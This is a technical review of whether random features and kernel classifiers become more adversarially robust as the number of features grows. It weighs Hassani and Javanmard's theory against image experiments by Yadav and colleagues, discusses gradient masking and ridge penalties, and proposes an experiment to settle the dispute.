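Hassani and Javanmard checked their formula only on simulated Gaussian data. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues trained random features models to classify images, and most became more robust as the number of features grew. They write that this calls the "practical validity" of Hassani and Javanmard's result into question. However, their training method differed from the one in the theorem, and a calculation below shows that this difference alone can reverse the effect of extra features.

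### Random features on images

The experiments use three image datasets: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (handwritten digits). Each has ten classes and 784 pixels per image.

Yadav and colleagues use random features to approximate two kernel machines. The features are waves such as cos(w·x), where w is drawn from a Gaussian distribution for the Gaussian kernel and a Cauchy distribution for the Laplacian kernel. The Cauchy distribution has heavy tails, so some of the Laplacian features oscillate very fast. With infinitely many features, the model becomes the kernel machine.

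For each kernel, they trained classifiers with 10,000 to 60,000 features on unaltered images, using either the squared loss or the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss extended to several classes). They tried ridge penalties of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and ten length scales, which determine how fast the features oscillate. They kept the settings with the highest accuracy on unaltered validation images.

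The adversary can change every pixel by up to ε, and the largest ε is 55/255 of the full brightness range. Yadav and colleagues compare two attacks:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a white-box attack, meaning that it uses the model's internals. It takes 100 steps along the gradient of the loss.
- SPSA is a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs. It estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby inputs.

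With Gaussian features, robust accuracy rose steadily with N on all three datasets, for both losses and under both attacks. Classifiers with Laplacian features trained with cross-entropy also became more robust as N grew. With the squared loss, adding Laplacian features improved clean accuracy, but robust accuracy varied erratically.

Yadav and colleagues show how robustness depends on N only in plots. Their tables give exact values for two classifiers, both with 50,000 features and trained with cross-entropy:

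| ε | Gaussian, FashionMNIST: PGD | Gaussian, FashionMNIST: SPSA | Laplacian, KMNIST: PGD | Laplacian, KMNIST: SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 1/255 | 84.6% | 85.7% | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 4/255 | 63.7% | 69.6% | 85.8% | 56.3% |
| 8/255 | 42.9% | 49.2% | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 6.9% | 16.0% | 81.1% | 8.6% |

Logistic regression with the Gaussian kernel, which corresponds to infinitely many features, has a robust accuracy of 72.3% on FashionMNIST at ε = 8/255, although its clean accuracy is 2.7 points lower than the random features classifier's. Its robust accuracy fits the upward trend, but Yadav and colleagues tuned the two classifiers separately, so the number of features may not explain the whole difference between them. LeNet, a small convolutional network, is less robust than the Gaussian classifier, with a robust accuracy of 26.9% under PGD at the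 same ε.

### Why PGD overstates the robustness of Laplacian features

SPSA does less damage than PGD to the Gaussian classifier, as expected of an attack with less information, but far more to the Laplacian one. At ε = 8/255, the Laplacian classifier's accuracy is 84.6% under PGD and 30.1% under SPSA. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks that rely on them.

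The heavy-tailed distribution of w probably causes the masking. When w is very long, cos(w·x) can rise and fall several times within the attack radius, so its slope at x poorly predicts its value a short distance away. The Gaussian distribution also produces some long vectors, but Yadav and colleagues find that PGD can recover from uninformative gradients over many steps.

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, so even the SPSA results are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. The erratic results for Laplacian features with the squared loss are therefore hard to interpret. Hassani and Javanmard's formula does not apply to them because it requires the model to be nearly linear within the attack radius.

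### How overparameterized the classifiers were

Yadav and colleagues do not state how many training images they used. Each of the three datasets has a standard training set of 60,000 images. If the researchers used nearly all of these, N/n ranged from about 1/6 to 1 for each of the ten outputs. The experiments would then barely reach the overparameterized range and could not show what happens further into it.

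They also trained classifiers on pairs of classes, with 5,000 and 20,000 features. Each pair has about 12,000 training images, so N/n would be about 0.4 and 1.7. Gaussian features became more robust here too, but two widths are too few to find a peak or a minimum.

With 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, n/d is about 77. At a similar ratio of 100, and under a weak attack, Hassani and Javanmard's theory predicts that robustness gets worse as N/n grows, even within this range. The small range of N/n therefore cannot explain the disagreement by itself.

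### How the training method changes the prediction

The theorem covers adversarial training without a ridge penalty, whereas Yadav and colleagues used ordinary training with one. To see how much this difference matters, we keep the theorem's isotropic Gaussian inputs and linear target and change only the training method. The following values come from solving the limiting equations for M and s with n/d = 77, τ² = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and are not published results.

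| Training method | Adversarial risk, N/n = 1/6 | Adversarial risk, N/n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the ridge penalty that minimizes standard risk | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary, no penalty | 0.79 | diverges |
| Adversarial, no penalty | 0.75 | 2.5 |

Extra features make the model slightly more robust under ordinary training with a tuned ridge penalty, but much less robust under adversarial training without a penalty. For the kind of training that Yadav and colleagues used, the theory predicts the direction they observed, so their results do not contradict the theorem.

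The ridge penalty matters most near N = n. Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 also limits the size of the weights there, but far less than the best ridge penalty does.

Yadav and colleagues report that the ridge penalty has little effect on robustness unless it is large, when it often improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. This may not count against the explanation above, because they varied the penalty for Laplacian kernel machines, which have infinitely many features. In the theory, a model of that size already behaves as if it had a ridge penalty, so adding another should change little. The same test on random features with N close to n would be more informative.

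### Other differences from the theorem

The choice of loss probably does not explain the disagreement. Gaussian features became more robust with both the squared loss and cross-entropy, and minimizing the squared loss on class labels is a form of regression.

Measuring accuracy instead of squared error could matter more, because shrinking a model's output can raise its squared error without changing its predicted classes. A model could therefore do badly on Hassani and Javanmard's measure but keep much of its robust accuracy.

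The images also have less label noise than most of the theoretical examples. Less noise should reduce the harm near N = n, but it would not remove the harm at very large N, since Hassani and Javanmard's noiseless curves for weak attacks still rise there.

### Is isotropy to blame?

Yadav and colleagues suggest that the theorem is pessimistic because of its "feature isotropy assumption", but they do not test this. (The theorem assumes isotropic inputs, which vary equally in every direction. The random features themselves are correlated.)

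Images are far from isotropic. Neighboring pixels are similar, so images vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and images of the same class often resemble each other. A classifier may therefore be able to separate the classes with a small gradient.

This could delay the harm from extra features. If fitting the signal needs only a small gradient, N must be larger before memorizing the labels needs an even smaller one. But the gradient needed for memorization keeps falling as features are added, so this argument gives no reason to expect structured inputs to prevent the harm altogether.

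Isotropy is therefore a plausible partial explanation, but the experiments provide no evidence for it. The calculation above shows that the results can be explained without isotropy, because ordinary training with a ridge penalty benefits from extra features even when the inputs are isotropic.

Yadav and colleagues also trained kernel machines adversarially, which comes closer to the theorem. For two classes, their method minimizes

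Σ ℓ_i(f(x_i)) + ε Σ ‖∇f(x_i)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖²,

where ℓ_i is the logistic loss on example i and ‖∇f(x_i)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. The last term penalizes the norm associated with the kernel, which corresponds to a penalty on ‖θ‖² in a model with infinitely many features. This training made the Gaussian kernel machine more robust, so adversarial training at infinite width does not always destroy the signal. However, the method includes the kind of penalty that should protect the signal, and it uses a classification loss. It also runs for a limited number of steps, which may act as early stopping.

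### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would change the training method and the inputs separately. It could use two FashionMNIST classes with labels of 1 and −1, a fixed set of 2,000 training images, and a model with Gaussian features trained with the squared loss. Varying N from 200 to 60,000 would vary N/n from 0.1 to 30. The ratio n/d would be about 2.6, close to the 3 in Hassani and Javanmard's simulations.

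At each N, the researchers would compare four training methods: ordinary and adversarial training, each with no penalty and with a tuned ridge penalty. They would repeat the comparison on whitened images, which are linearly transformed to have the same variance in every direction. Whitening changes distances, so they would have to choose attack sizes that do comparable damage to the same reference classifier.

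The two explanations make different predictions about unpenalized adversarial training at large N:

- If the training method explains the disagreement, robustness should fall with N on both the original and the whitened images.
- If isotropy explains it, robustness should fall only on the whitened images.

Robustness could also fall on both datasets, but at a larger N on the original images. The experiment should report worst-case squared error as well as robust accuracy, since the theorem concerns squared error. It should also include SPSA attacks to check for gradient masking.

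### Width in adversarially trained networks

Random features models cannot learn their first layer, so results about them may not carry over to ordinary networks. Early experiments suggested that adversarial training benefits from wide networks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found a more complicated pattern by splitting robust accuracy into two parts. An image counts toward robust accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Their term "perturbation stability" means the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the prediction is correct.

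They trained WideResNet-34 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimizes

clean loss + λ · (penalty for predictions that change under attack).

With λ fixed, wider networks had higher clean accuracy but lower perturbation stability. The effect on robust accuracy depends on which change is larger. A network with five times the base number of channels per layer was slightly more robust than one with ten times, even though the wider network had roughly four times as many parameters.

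Wu and colleagues recommend a larger λ for wider networks, because a value tuned on a small network can be too low for a large one. They therefore do not conclude that wide networks are inherently less robust. They also found that during robust overfitting, robust accuracy fell late in training mainly because predictions became less stable, not because clean accuracy got worse.

Hassani and Javanmard say these findings align with their own, but the similarity is limited. Wu and colleagues' wider networks are more accurate on clean images but less stable, whereas a very wide random features model trained adversarially without a penalty is less accurate and too flat. A larger λ can therefore help the networks, but a stronger penalty on the gradient would not help the random features model.

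More recent experiments do not show a clear increase in robust overfitting with width. *Concave Certificates* (2026) reports that the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with width or depth in convolutional networks trained adversarially on 1,000 MNIST images, with ten runs for each attack size. With 1,024 units in the last hidden layer, the output layer alone has more than 10,000 weights, so these networks were already heavily overparameterized. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens as a network first becomes large enough to fit its training data. A stable gap also does not guarantee stable robustness, because training and test accuracy can fall together.

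Yadav and colleagues compared LeNet with WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network, after ordinary training on the same datasets. On FashionMNIST, the larger network had higher clean accuracy (93.6% against 90.5%) but much lower accuracy under PGD attacks at ε = 4/255 (13.5% against 55.7%). On KMNIST, the larger network was more robust up to ε = 12/255 and less robust at 20/255. The networks also differ in depth, architecture and length of training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of parameters.
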